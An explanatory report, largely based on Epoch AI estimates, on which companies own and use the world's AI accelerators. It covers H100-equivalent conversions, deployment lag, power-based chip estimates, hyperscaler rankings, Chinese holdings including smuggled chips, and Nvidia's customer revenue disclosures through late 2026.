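# Who holds the world's AI compute: the chip fleets of hyperscalers, frontier developers and neoclouds

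## What does it mean for a company to hold AI compute?

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Almost all of it comes from accelerators, chips designed for AI calculations, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold accelerators with the combined power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute.

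Almost none of these owners publishes a count of its chips, so Epoch AI, a research group that shares its data and code, estimates their holdings from chipmakers' revenue, reports of large purchases, power figures and satellite images. Where the evidence allows, it runs a simulation many times, drawing each uncertain input from a range, and gives the median with a 90% interval (the 5th to the 95th percentile). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the companies that bought them, while its *AI Chip Users* assigns computing power to the developers that train and run models on it. Many chips appear in both databases under different companies, because a company can hold compute by ordering, owning, running or renting it.

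### Accelerators and the companies that buy them

Running a neural network is mostly multiplying and adding numbers, and an accelerator does a very large number of these operations at once. Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators, which it calls GPUs (graphics processing units). Its two main recent generations are Hopper (the H100 and H200) and Blackwell (the B200 and B300). Google designs its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and buys it through the chip company Broadcom. Amazon has one called Trainium. Accelerators run inside servers. A typical H100 server holds eight, and the usual Blackwell system, a rack called the NVL72, holds 72.

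The buyers fall into a few groups. The hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest US data-center companies. Microsoft, for example, rents accelerators to other firms through its cloud business and also runs its own products on them. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out accelerators, and CoreWeave is the largest. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. OpenAI rents nearly all the chips it uses.

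Some companies belong in more than one group. Google DeepMind is a frontier developer inside a hyperscaler. xAI, which develops the Grok models and has been part of SpaceX since 2026, trains on SpaceX's own chips. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent a whole data center of these chips to Anthropic, a competitor of xAI.

### The H100-equivalent

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a bare count of them means little. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e, by comparing its peak speed with that of one H100:

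H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The seventh-generation TPU, or TPUv7, performs about 2.3 times as many, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion, about two-thirds as many as an H100, so one million Trainium2s equal about 660,000 H100e. Two companies that each announced a million chips could differ more than threefold in computing power.

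"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits, which makes the arithmetic fast but less precise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that 8-bit was chosen because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to run models and the major labs also use them in training. Another precision would usually produce similar ratios, since most chips get faster in proportion as the numbers get shorter.

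H100e figures leave out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. An H200 therefore counts the same as an H100, although SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 with 80. The figures also leave out software, which determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed its owner achieves. These omissions can distort trends as well as comparisons. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times.

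### Ordered, delivered, running and used by others

News reports about a company's chips can refer to any of four quantities.

Ordered chips are those a company has contracted for or announced. Companies place orders well before the hardware arrives, and they sometimes change them. By January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each reportedly ordered at least $10 billion worth of Blackwell racks. Buyers cancelled or delayed some of these orders after the racks had heating problems.

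Delivered chips are those the vendor has handed over and booked as revenue. Most estimates of what a company owns are counts of delivered chips. They exclude Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, but include chips that have not yet reached their owner, because Nvidia often sells to a server maker first and books the sale at that point.

Running chips are installed, connected and powered up. Epoch AI counts running chips for xAI, whose data centers it can observe, but counts Google's and Microsoft's chips from sales. Comparisons therefore somewhat understate xAI's compute relative to a hyperscaler's.

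Rented chips are those used by someone other than their owner. Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company when it counts owners and to the developer when it counts users. A chip counts as used if it is available to the developer, even if it is sometimes idle.

One group of chips at Abilene, Texas, has been counted in all four ways. Abilene is the flagship site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program with Oracle and the investment firm SoftBank. In 2025 TechSpot reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for the site, and the Financial Times put the number at 400,000 GB200s, the form in which Nvidia sells most B200s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates points out that these figures don't match, because 400,000 chips at under $50,000 each would cost about $20 billion. The larger sum may include other equipment or a later expansion, so an order reported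 in dollars is a poor guide even to the number of chips ordered.

Nvidia usually sells its processors to a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds them into racks. Oracle buys the racks, and it began delivering them to Abilene in June 2025. The building belongs to a different business. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists Crusoe, a neocloud, as the site's developer and operator, and OpenAI as the end customer through Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* says the first building, with about 50,000 GB200s, became fully operational around September 26, 2025. It bases that date on Crusoe's announcement that the first phase was live and on a satellite image in which the first building looked complete, with its equipment in place and many cars neatly parked, while trucks and construction equipment were still at work on the second.

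A single GB200 in that building, worth about 2.5 H100e, enters the totals as follows.

| Count | When the chip enters it | Whose total it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Oracle places the order | Oracle's |
| Delivered | Nvidia books the sale to the server maker | Oracle's, as the eventual owner |
| Running | The first building goes live, about September 2025 | Oracle's |
| Used by someone other than the owner | The first building goes live | OpenAI's |

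Neither Crusoe, whose name is on the building, nor the server maker adds any chips to its fleet. Adding Oracle's fleet to OpenAI's counts the GB200 twice, and longer rental chains make the error worse. Microsoft rents some accelerators from neoclouds and rents them out again to its own customers, so three companies can describe the same hardware as their capacity.

Ownership and use are both less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, xAI's newer data center in Memphis, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI for simplicity. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes that computing power in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it, but tries to exclude the equivalent from OpenAI's because OpenAI did not pay Microsoft for it. Including or excluding this computing power can change a developer's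 figure by 10% to 25%.

### Deployment lag

Deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and the day it starts running in a data center. In that time, the server maker assembles and ships the machines, and technicians at the data center install and test them, sometimes while waiting for power. Evidence on the length of the lag is limited. In May 2025, CoreWeave said installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. Those figures exclude the server maker's time. Faults in a new product can lengthen the lag across the industry. In early 2025, heating problems in GB200 racks left cloud companies with servers they could not use for months.

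Even a delay this short matters because the stock grows so fast. The world's computing power roughly tripled in 2025, equivalent to growth of about 32% per quarter. At that rate, about 24% of all the computing power ever sold is less than three months old. Epoch AI adjusts for the delay by using cumulative sales from an earlier date. With a one-quarter lag, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e out of 20 million. With a two-quarter lag, the figure drops to about 12 million.

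Both numbers are estimates. The 16 million is a reference case, and Epoch AI's later models allow for a lag of anywhere from half a quarter to two quarters before chips enter service. The method also assumes the same lag for every chip, so it underestimates the number running if some chips wait much longer than others. For example, if the stock had tripled to 20 million in a year, and two-thirds of chips sat in storage for a full year while the rest went straight into service, about 11 million would be running. A uniform lag of one year would give fewer than 7 million.

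The lag also affects shares. A longer lag shrinks the world total but leaves OpenAI's figure almost unchanged, because that figure comes from data centers that are already running. OpenAI's share of running compute at the end of 2025 is about 11% with a one-quarter lag and 14% with a two-quarter lag.

### From gigawatts to chips

Companies that keep their chip counts private often disclose electrical capacity. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it did so in gigawatts. CoreWeave reported its capacity in megawatts for every quarter of 2025 but did not give matching GPU counts. A power figure covers a fleet of mixed chips in one number without revealing which chips they are. Outsiders can partly check such a figure because cooling equipment is visible from above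 and permit applications are public.

The conversion starts from the power each chip needs in a working server. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts, but its share of the server's power, including the ordinary processors and other parts, is 1,275 watts. Epoch AI adds 14% for the remaining computing equipment, for a total of about 1,450 watts. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100s. CoreWeave's filings are consistent with this estimate. In 2024 the company added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all of them Hoppers, and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per GPU.

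A GB200 needs more power, about 2,090 watts by the same method, but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of them provides about 1,210 H100e. At the end of 2025, the typical Nvidia fleet had roughly three Hoppers for every two Blackwells, which works out to 945 H100e per megawatt. Older A100s lower the average a little, so about 900 H100e per megawatt is a fair round number for a 2025 Nvidia fleet. At that rate, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100e.

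The rate depends on the hardware, and it rises as new chips replace old ones.

| Fleet | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper only | about 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 750 |
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell, end of 2025 | about 945 |
| Google TPU, fifth generation onward | about 1,010 |
| Nvidia Blackwell only, as at Abilene | about 1,240 |

All these rates apply to IT power, the electricity that computing equipment draws. A data center also needs power for cooling and loses some in its electrical systems, so in Epoch AI's models the whole facility draws between 1.1 and 1.7 times its IT power. Announcements often don't specify whether a figure is for IT power or the whole facility. Most news reports put the Abilene site at 1.2 gigawatts, while Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 824 megawatts. Applying the Blackwell rate to the larger number would overstate the site's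 computing power by nearly half. OpenAI also didn't specify which it meant by its 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it meant IT power; if it meant whole facilities, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

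## Which companies own the most AI compute?

Google owns more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft was second with about 3.4 million, followed by Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its comparison of the hyperscalers because it had not finalized the figures.

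| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 (90% interval) | Share of world total | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million (TPUs alone: 3.1–4.5 million) | 25% | TPU, some Nvidia |
| Microsoft | about 3.4 million | 17% | Nvidia |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% | Nvidia, Trainium |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million (0.81–0.87 million) | 4% | Nvidia |
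| xAI | about 0.55 million | 3% | Nvidia |
| Chinese companies together | about 1.2 million | just over 5% | Huawei, Nvidia |
| Everyone else | about 3 million | 16% | mostly Nvidia |

The shares are out of a total of about 20 million H100e, and the last row is that total minus the named owners' holdings. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed because they rent nearly all the chips they use.

According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Sales in 2025 were about 13 million H100e. If that growth continued, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million, and everything in the table would make up less than 40% of the stock at the end of 2026.

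Google has probably kept its lead. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, half the computing power of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025. But some of the new TPUs may belong to Anthropic, which ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom. Epoch AI interprets Broadcom's comments to mean that the company aims to deliver one gigawatt of Anthropic's order in 2026, or about 600,000 chips. Those would equal about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle's fleet at the end of 2025.

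### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each chipmaker has sold, mostly from its revenue and average prices, and then divides those chips among the buyers. It assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google, all Trainiums to Amazon, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips, which provide most of the world's AI compute, are harder to divide. For these, Epoch AI relies on Nvidia's statements about its largest customers and on analysts' estimates of what each one bought. For xAI and CoreWeave, it uses the capacity of their data centers instead. It puts chips that it can't assign to a particular owner in an "Other" category.

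The result is a running total of purchases. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, and its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other chipmakers. Neither the retired chips nor the missing earlier sales affect the totals much yet, because chips sold in the last two years make up most of the stock.

Epoch AI also uses "owner" loosely, as with Colossus 2. It disregards lenders' claims on a data center and outside investors' stakes, which Meta's planned Hyperion site will also have. Its ownership data therefore don't show what is on a company's balance sheet.

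### Which places in the ranking are secure

Comparing two owners' intervals can be misleading, because a single mistake may affect both. If Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's total sales is 10% too high, its estimates for Microsoft and Oracle are also about 10% too high. That possibility widens both intervals, even though it barely affects which company owns more.

Microsoft's lead over Meta is more certain than it might seem from their separate intervals, because both companies depend mainly on Nvidia and share the uncertainty about its total sales. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 and 14 million H100e, and one customer bought 20% to 24% of them while another bought 15% to 18%. The first customer would own between 2.0 and 3.4 million H100e, and the second between 1.5 and 2.5 million. The two ranges overlap, but the first customer owns more whatever Nvidia's total is, because 20% of any total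 is more than 18% of it.

The argument doesn't apply to companies with their own chips, since Epoch AI could be right about Nvidia and wrong about TPUs. Even so, Google's first place looks fairly safe. If its TPU total were at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, Google would still have more than 4 million H100e, including just over 1 million from Nvidia chips. Microsoft would need about a fifth more compute than Epoch AI estimates to match that.

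Amazon's third place is much less certain. Epoch AI is less confident in its Trainium figures than in those for any other chip. In March 2026, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2s from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It had inferred the old number from Project Rainier, a large Amazon data-center project, and based the new one on sales volumes that Amazon had disclosed. The cut removed about 0.7 million H100e, roughly three times the present gap between Amazon and Meta. Under the old estimate, Amazon would have been close behind Microsoft. Another cut of that size would put it well below Meta.

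CoreWeave and xAI are also difficult to compare because CoreWeave's total includes chips waiting for installation, while xAI's covers mostly chips already running. To match CoreWeave, xAI would have needed another 300,000 H100e, or about 120,000 GB200s, delivered but not yet in use. CoreWeave's interval is narrow because the company publishes its power capacity and has published GPU counts for earlier years.

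The intervals also don't account for factors the H100e leaves out, such as memory and software. According to Epoch AI, the conversion is most accurate for training, so companies with close totals, such as Amazon and Meta, could switch places in a ranking based on running models.

### Why the hyperscalers' share changed from two-thirds to 71%

The five hyperscalers controlled 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's current figure. Epoch had earlier put their share at about two-thirds, in a newsletter about its ownership data.

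A correction probably explains the increase. Epoch AI (2026) reported in its changelog that it had mistakenly counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other". Correcting this on April 15 reduced the world total by about 1 million H100e but did not change the hyperscalers' holdings. Those holdings total about 14.2 million H100e, which is 68% (about two-thirds) of 21 million and 71% of 20 million.

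Articles written before the correction may still give the lower share. Nothing about the five companies had changed, so the error shows how much their share can depend on the part of the market that outsiders know least about.

### Chips without a named owner

Epoch AI can't fully break down the ownership of about a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia's chips. It thinks neoclouds, of which there are dozens, may own most of it. Tesla is one known owner in this group, and reported 120,000 H100e for training at the end of September 2025. Nvidia says 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects meant to give countries their own AI capacity. Nvidia lists Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main locations. Governments usually promote these projects, but companies own them, and many of those companies are neoclouds.

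Large neoclouds don't seem to account for all of the remainder. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave benefits from that comparison, but if it is right, those 15 companies own less than 0.85 million H100e. More than 2 million H100e would belong to smaller or Asian cloud companies, other businesses, public institutions and smugglers' customers. An unlisted company is unlikely to belong in the top five, because it would need about a third of the whole category to match Oracle.

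Smuggled chips could make up between a tenth and half of the "Other" category. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that buyers there obtained between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of smuggled Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that these chips passed through server makers and small cloud companies, mostly in Asia, rather than through the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. Smuggling therefore changes who owns part of the "Other" category without adding to the world total.

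Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100e from official purchases at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI figures that the New York Times reported and Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quoted. About 400,000 of these came from Nvidia chips, and most of the rest came from Huawei chips. Including smuggled chips, the total would be 1.5 to 2.8 million, or 7% to 14% of the world's compute. At the upper end, Chinese companies together would own more compute than Amazon. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its charts as a separate category on April 30, 2026, so charts from before and after that date aren't directly comparable.

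Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is what one would expect if exporters had hidden shipments of restricted chips, but it doesn't show which chips they shipped.

Counts by location give China a larger share than the official ownership figures do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has arrived in the United States and about 10% in China. By that measure, China has about 14% as much compute as the United States. The research firm Bernstein, cited by the Wall Street Journal, estimated the same ratio for 2025. A country's share by location can be higher or lower than its share by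 ownership. American hyperscalers build data centers abroad, and Chinese companies rent chips outside China that others own.

Epoch AI's world total leaves out the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, because those companies make far fewer of them than Google and Amazon do. It also excludes Nvidia's unsold inventory.

### What the hyperscalers plan to spend

Hyperscalers tell investors how much capex they expect in the coming year. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year, Microsoft $190 billion, Google's parent company Alphabet $180–190 billion and Meta $125–145 billion, according to AllMind's *'Magnificent 7' earnings rush reveals AI spending surge*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* gives the widely reported total, which is up 77% from $410 billion in 2025.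 That total uses the top of each range, and the low ends add up to $695 billion.

Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet had raised its range by $5 billion and that its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expected a significant further increase in 2027. In October 2026 Amazon kept its plan unchanged while reporting negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion, meaning that it had invested more cash than its business brought in (Parekh, 2026, *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196*). A June analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five hyperscalers' combined capex would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or bring in outside investors to keep buying at the same rate.

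Capex is a poor guide to who owns the most compute. Amazon spent the most in 2025, followed by Microsoft and then Google, but Google had the largest fleet. Much of Amazon's capex went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Google spent only $12–13 billion of its $90 billion capex on about 2 million TPUs from Broadcom, or roughly $6,000 each. Oracle leases its buildings, so the "vast majority" of its capex pays for equipment, and each dollar buys more computing power than it would for a company that also builds its data centers.

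Price changes also make it harder to compare capex between years. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to higher memory chip prices, which increase capex without adding accelerators.

### Why purchase commitments are not chip counts

Large technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory by August 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*). Google had committed the most, at $811 billion, while Apple had committed $57 billion.

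A purchase commitment is a contract that obliges a company to pay for goods or services it hasn't yet received. Companies disclose the amounts in financial filings, generally without listing the products, quantities or prices. Besides accelerators, the contracts can cover memory, networking equipment and ordinary servers, and deliveries can stretch over several years. Google's $811 billion is more than four times Alphabet's planned capex for 2026, so most of it can't be for equipment Google will pay for that year. Apple's inclusion is another reason for caution, because Apple buys memory and processors for phones and laptops.

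Without a breakdown of the commitments, we can't tell how many chips they would buy. If all $811 billion went to GB200s, at just under $50,000 each including a share of the rack, it would buy over 16 million of them. That is about 40 million H100e, twice the world's stock at the end of 2025. If only a tenth went to accelerators, it would buy 4 million H100e at the same price, and the number would be different again if Google spent the money on TPUs. Adding the commitments to the capex plans would count servers twice, because the cost of a server ordered under one of these contracts becomes part of capex in the year it arrives.

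## How much of Nvidia's output do the largest buyers take?

The five hyperscalers accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. Nvidia doesn't publish sales by company, but Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's share was about 21% and Oracle's 7–8%. Microsoft's and Oracle's totals in the ranking depend mainly on these estimates.

### The anonymous customers in Nvidia's filings

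US accounting rules require companies to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue, but not to name it. In the quarter ending July 2025, "Customer A" provided 23% of Nvidia's revenue and "Customer B" 16% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). A year earlier, the top two customers had provided 14% and 11%. For fiscal 2026, which ended on January 25, 2026, Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists one customer at 22% and another at 14%, or 36% together.

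These percentages cover direct customers, companies that buy from Nvidia itself, so they don't show who ended up with the chips. A server maker that builds racks for several hyperscalers can be Nvidia's largest customer without keeping any of the racks, so such a company is the usual candidate for Customer A.

Nvidia's largest direct customer in fiscal 2026 must have been American, which rules out Foxconn and the other Taiwanese manufacturers. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. The largest customer's 22% of revenue was about $47.5 billion, while all Taiwanese customers together paid $42.3 billion and Chinese customers paid less than half of that. The customer could be an American server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, or a cloud company or AI developer, since Nvidia also lists these among its direct customers. Its 22% share is close to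 estimates of Microsoft's, but that is weak evidence that it was Microsoft. In fiscal 2025 no direct customer exceeded 12%, while Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19%, so Microsoft must have bought much of its hardware through other companies that year.

Direct customers' shares of revenue also change abruptly. Nvidia reported that three direct customers provided 21%, 17% and 16% of its revenue in the quarter ending April 2026. In the next quarter only one was above 10%, at 16%. The April quarter's largest customer must have fallen below 10%, because a 16% share would have given it about 18% of revenue for the half-year, and the highest half-year share was 16%. Its purchases therefore fell from about $17 billion to less than $10 billion in three months. Hyperscalers could cause such a drop by moving orders from one server maker to another, without changing who owns the chips.

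Nvidia estimates how much its indirect customers buy through server makers, using purchase orders, product specifications, its own sales data and other sources. It estimates that 76% of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 came from hardware for end customers in the United States and Europe. Some indirect customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue, but Nvidia doesn't name them or give their shares. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's statements about hyperscalers cover both direct and indirect purchases.

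In its filing for the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia also estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This is very likely OpenAI, which uses the same phrase to describe itself. Nvidia had already counted the revenue as sales to the cloud companies or their suppliers, so this AI company isn't an additional buyer.

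### Nvidia's hyperscale revenue

Until 2026, Nvidia gave only approximate figures for hyperscalers' share of its data-center revenue. It attributed about 45% to cloud companies in the quarter ending July 2024, and about 50% to large cloud companies in several later quarters. For the quarter ending January 2026, it attributed "slightly over 50%" to hyperscalers, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said this meant the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers.

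In May 2026 Nvidia began to publish dollar figures for two categories of data-center revenue. Hyperscale covers what Nvidia defined as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, and AI Clouds, Industrial, and Enterprise (ACIE) covers everyone else. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the split would help investors understand a business that had grown so large. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants to Decouple Its Reputation From Meta, Amazon, Google, and Microsoft* interpreted it as an attempt to show investors that Nvidia's revenue was becoming more diverse.

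In August, Nvidia reported hyperscale revenue of $43.1 billion for the quarter ending April 2026, up from the $37.9 billion it had reported for the same quarter in May.

| Quarter ending | Data-center revenue | Hyperscale, May version | Hyperscale, August version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | $17.6 billion (45%) | $22.3 billion (57%) | $4.7 billion |
| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | $23.9 billion (58%) | $24.2 billion (59%) | $0.3 billion |
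| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $30.3 billion (59%) | $35.1 billion (69%) | $4.8 billion |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $33.8 billion (54%) | $42.2 billion (68%) | $8.4 billion |
| **Fiscal 2026** | **$193.7 billion** | **$105.6 billion (55%)** | **$123.8 billion (64%)** | **$18.1 billion** |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $37.9 billion (50%) | $43.1 billion (57%) | $5.2 billion |

Nvidia explained in a footnote that it had moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale "due to a change in their business model" and had revised earlier quarters to match. Total data-center revenue stayed the same. If Nvidia changed nothing else, the last column shows what that company bought.

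Nvidia didn't name the company. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SPCX Now Accounts for 5% of Nvidia Revenue* (2026), the investor Gene Munster concluded that it was SpaceX, the owner of xAI. SpaceX's agreement to rent computing capacity to Anthropic would fit a change of business model, and IDC (2026) treated it as evidence that SpaceX could sell capacity on a large scale. The timing also fits, because the unnamed buyer's purchases rose from $0.2 billion in the quarter ending April 2024 to $2.8 billion in the next, when xAI was installing the first chips at its Colossus 1 data center. Oracle is a much poorer match, because the unnamed buyer bought only $0.3 billion in the quarter when Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene.

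Munster put SpaceX at about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the April 2026 quarter, but the $5.2 billion difference is about 6% of that revenue.

If the company is SpaceX, xAI may own far more compute than the 0.55 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates. At the GB200's price of about $20,000 per H100e, $18.1 billion would buy roughly 0.9 million H100e, and purchases in fiscal 2025 would add about 0.2 million. xAI would then have about 1.1 million H100e, roughly level with Oracle. Much of the gap could be chips that are not yet running, since Epoch AI counts mostly running chips for xAI and almost half of the $18.1 billion came in the quarter ending January 2026. Without that quarter, the total is about 0.7 million H100e.

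### What the reclassification does to older estimates

Epoch AI wrote its method in April 2026, before either history existed. For the January 2026 quarter, it lowered the five hyperscalers' shares to total 53%, its interpretation of "slightly over 50%". The May history puts the total at 54%, which supports that choice. The August history puts it at 68%, but the increase comes entirely from the added company.

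The August version should therefore not replace the share Epoch AI assigned to the five hyperscalers. Using it would raise their fiscal 2026 purchases by 17% over the May version. If the added company is SpaceX, it would also count xAI's chips twice, because Epoch AI lists xAI separately.

Even the May version may include more than the five hyperscalers, because Nvidia hasn't published a list of members. It also conflicts with Nvidia's earlier statement that large cloud companies, a group that Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta, accounted for just under 50% of data-center revenue in the April 2025 quarter. The May version gives only 45% for that quarter, although its category is supposed to also include consumer internet companies. Nvidia must have changed either its estimates or how it groups customers.

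Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for its most recent quarter, which ended on October 25, 2026. Hyperscale made up $60.1 billion and ACIE $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hyperscale's share was 56%, up from 55% in the July quarter. Hyperscale revenue for the nine months to October 25 came to about $152 billion, more than in all of fiscal 2026, even using the August version of that year's figure.

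Kress said in August that customers other than hyperscalers would make up "roughly half" of Nvidia's data-center business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*). These customers also buy chips that hyperscalers will use, so the split reflects who owns the chips more closely than who uses them. Nvidia attributed part of ACIE's growth in the July quarter to hyperscalers renting from AI clouds, its term for neoclouds.

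### Estimates for named companies

Two sets of analyst estimates divide Nvidia's sales among named hyperscalers. Omdia, a research firm, estimated in late 2024 how many Hopper chips each company had bought that year. Analysts at Bloomberg estimated each one's share of Nvidia's total revenue, most recently in January 2025. Epoch AI combined the two sets for 2024 and then adjusted the shares for 2025.

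| Buyer | Hoppers bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of total revenue (Bloomberg) | Share of data-center revenue, 2024 (Epoch AI) | Share of data-center revenue, 2025 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 9.3% | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.5% | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 5.6% | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | not given | about 5% | 7–8% |

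Bloomberg and Omdia both give Microsoft about twice as much of Nvidia's output as Meta, but they provide less support for the largest buyers' combined share. Omdia's estimate of Nvidia's total sales was much lower than Epoch AI's, perhaps because it covered only part of the year. Epoch AI used Omdia's counts only as proportions, and scaled them so that the five companies made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue. It chose 45% to agree with Bloomberg, whose four companies add up to 41.4%, so Omdia's scaled figures can't confirm Bloomberg's total.

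Bloomberg's percentages are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, including gaming chips. Data-center products made up about 88% of revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI divided the combined estimates by 0.88. For example, 19% of total revenue becomes about 21% of data-center revenue.

Epoch AI had no analyst estimates for 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as in 2024. It therefore looked for shares that would fit both Nvidia's statements and the hyperscalers' capex. In the 2024 estimates, Microsoft, Amazon and Google together accounted for 37% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Even with Oracle, the total would have been below 45%, while Nvidia attributed about 50% to large cloud companies. Epoch AI raised the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle to close most of the gap.

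Capex offers another way to check the estimates for Meta and Microsoft, which rely mainly on Nvidia. Their estimated spending on Nvidia products had reached about 30% of their capex in 2024. If Meta had stayed at 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capex would have fallen, even though AI was probably driving most of that capex growth. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%. A later section covers Meta's own statements about its purchases.

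A rough model that estimated Nvidia purchases from capital expenditure gave lower shares, about 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta. Epoch AI considered these consistent with the analysts' estimates, but the gap gives a fair idea of how uncertain the shares are.

Capex is a weaker guide to Amazon's and Google's Nvidia purchases because both companies also spend heavily on their own chips, so Epoch AI relied partly on reported orders. By August 2024 Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, or 8% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in fiscal 2026. Because of later cancellations and delays, it's unclear how many Google received. Epoch AI thinks either company's share is unlikely to be as low as 5% or as high as 15%.

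Nvidia's hyperscale figures can now be used to check Epoch AI's allocation as a whole. Epoch AI's shares for the five companies add up to 59–60% for most of 2025 and 53% for the last quarter. The revenue-weighted average is about 57%, compared with 54.5% in Nvidia's May version. Reducing every share in proportion to match Nvidia's figure would lower Microsoft's from 21% to about 20%. Nvidia's figures therefore support Epoch AI's total, but they don't show whether it divided that total correctly among the five companies.

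### From a revenue share to a number of chips

Customers buy different products at different prices, so Epoch AI makes two adjustments when it estimates a company's share of Nvidia's chips from its share of Nvidia's revenue. It leaves out the slower chips that Nvidia designed for China, which American hyperscalers have no reason to buy, and it allows for the discounts that large customers get.

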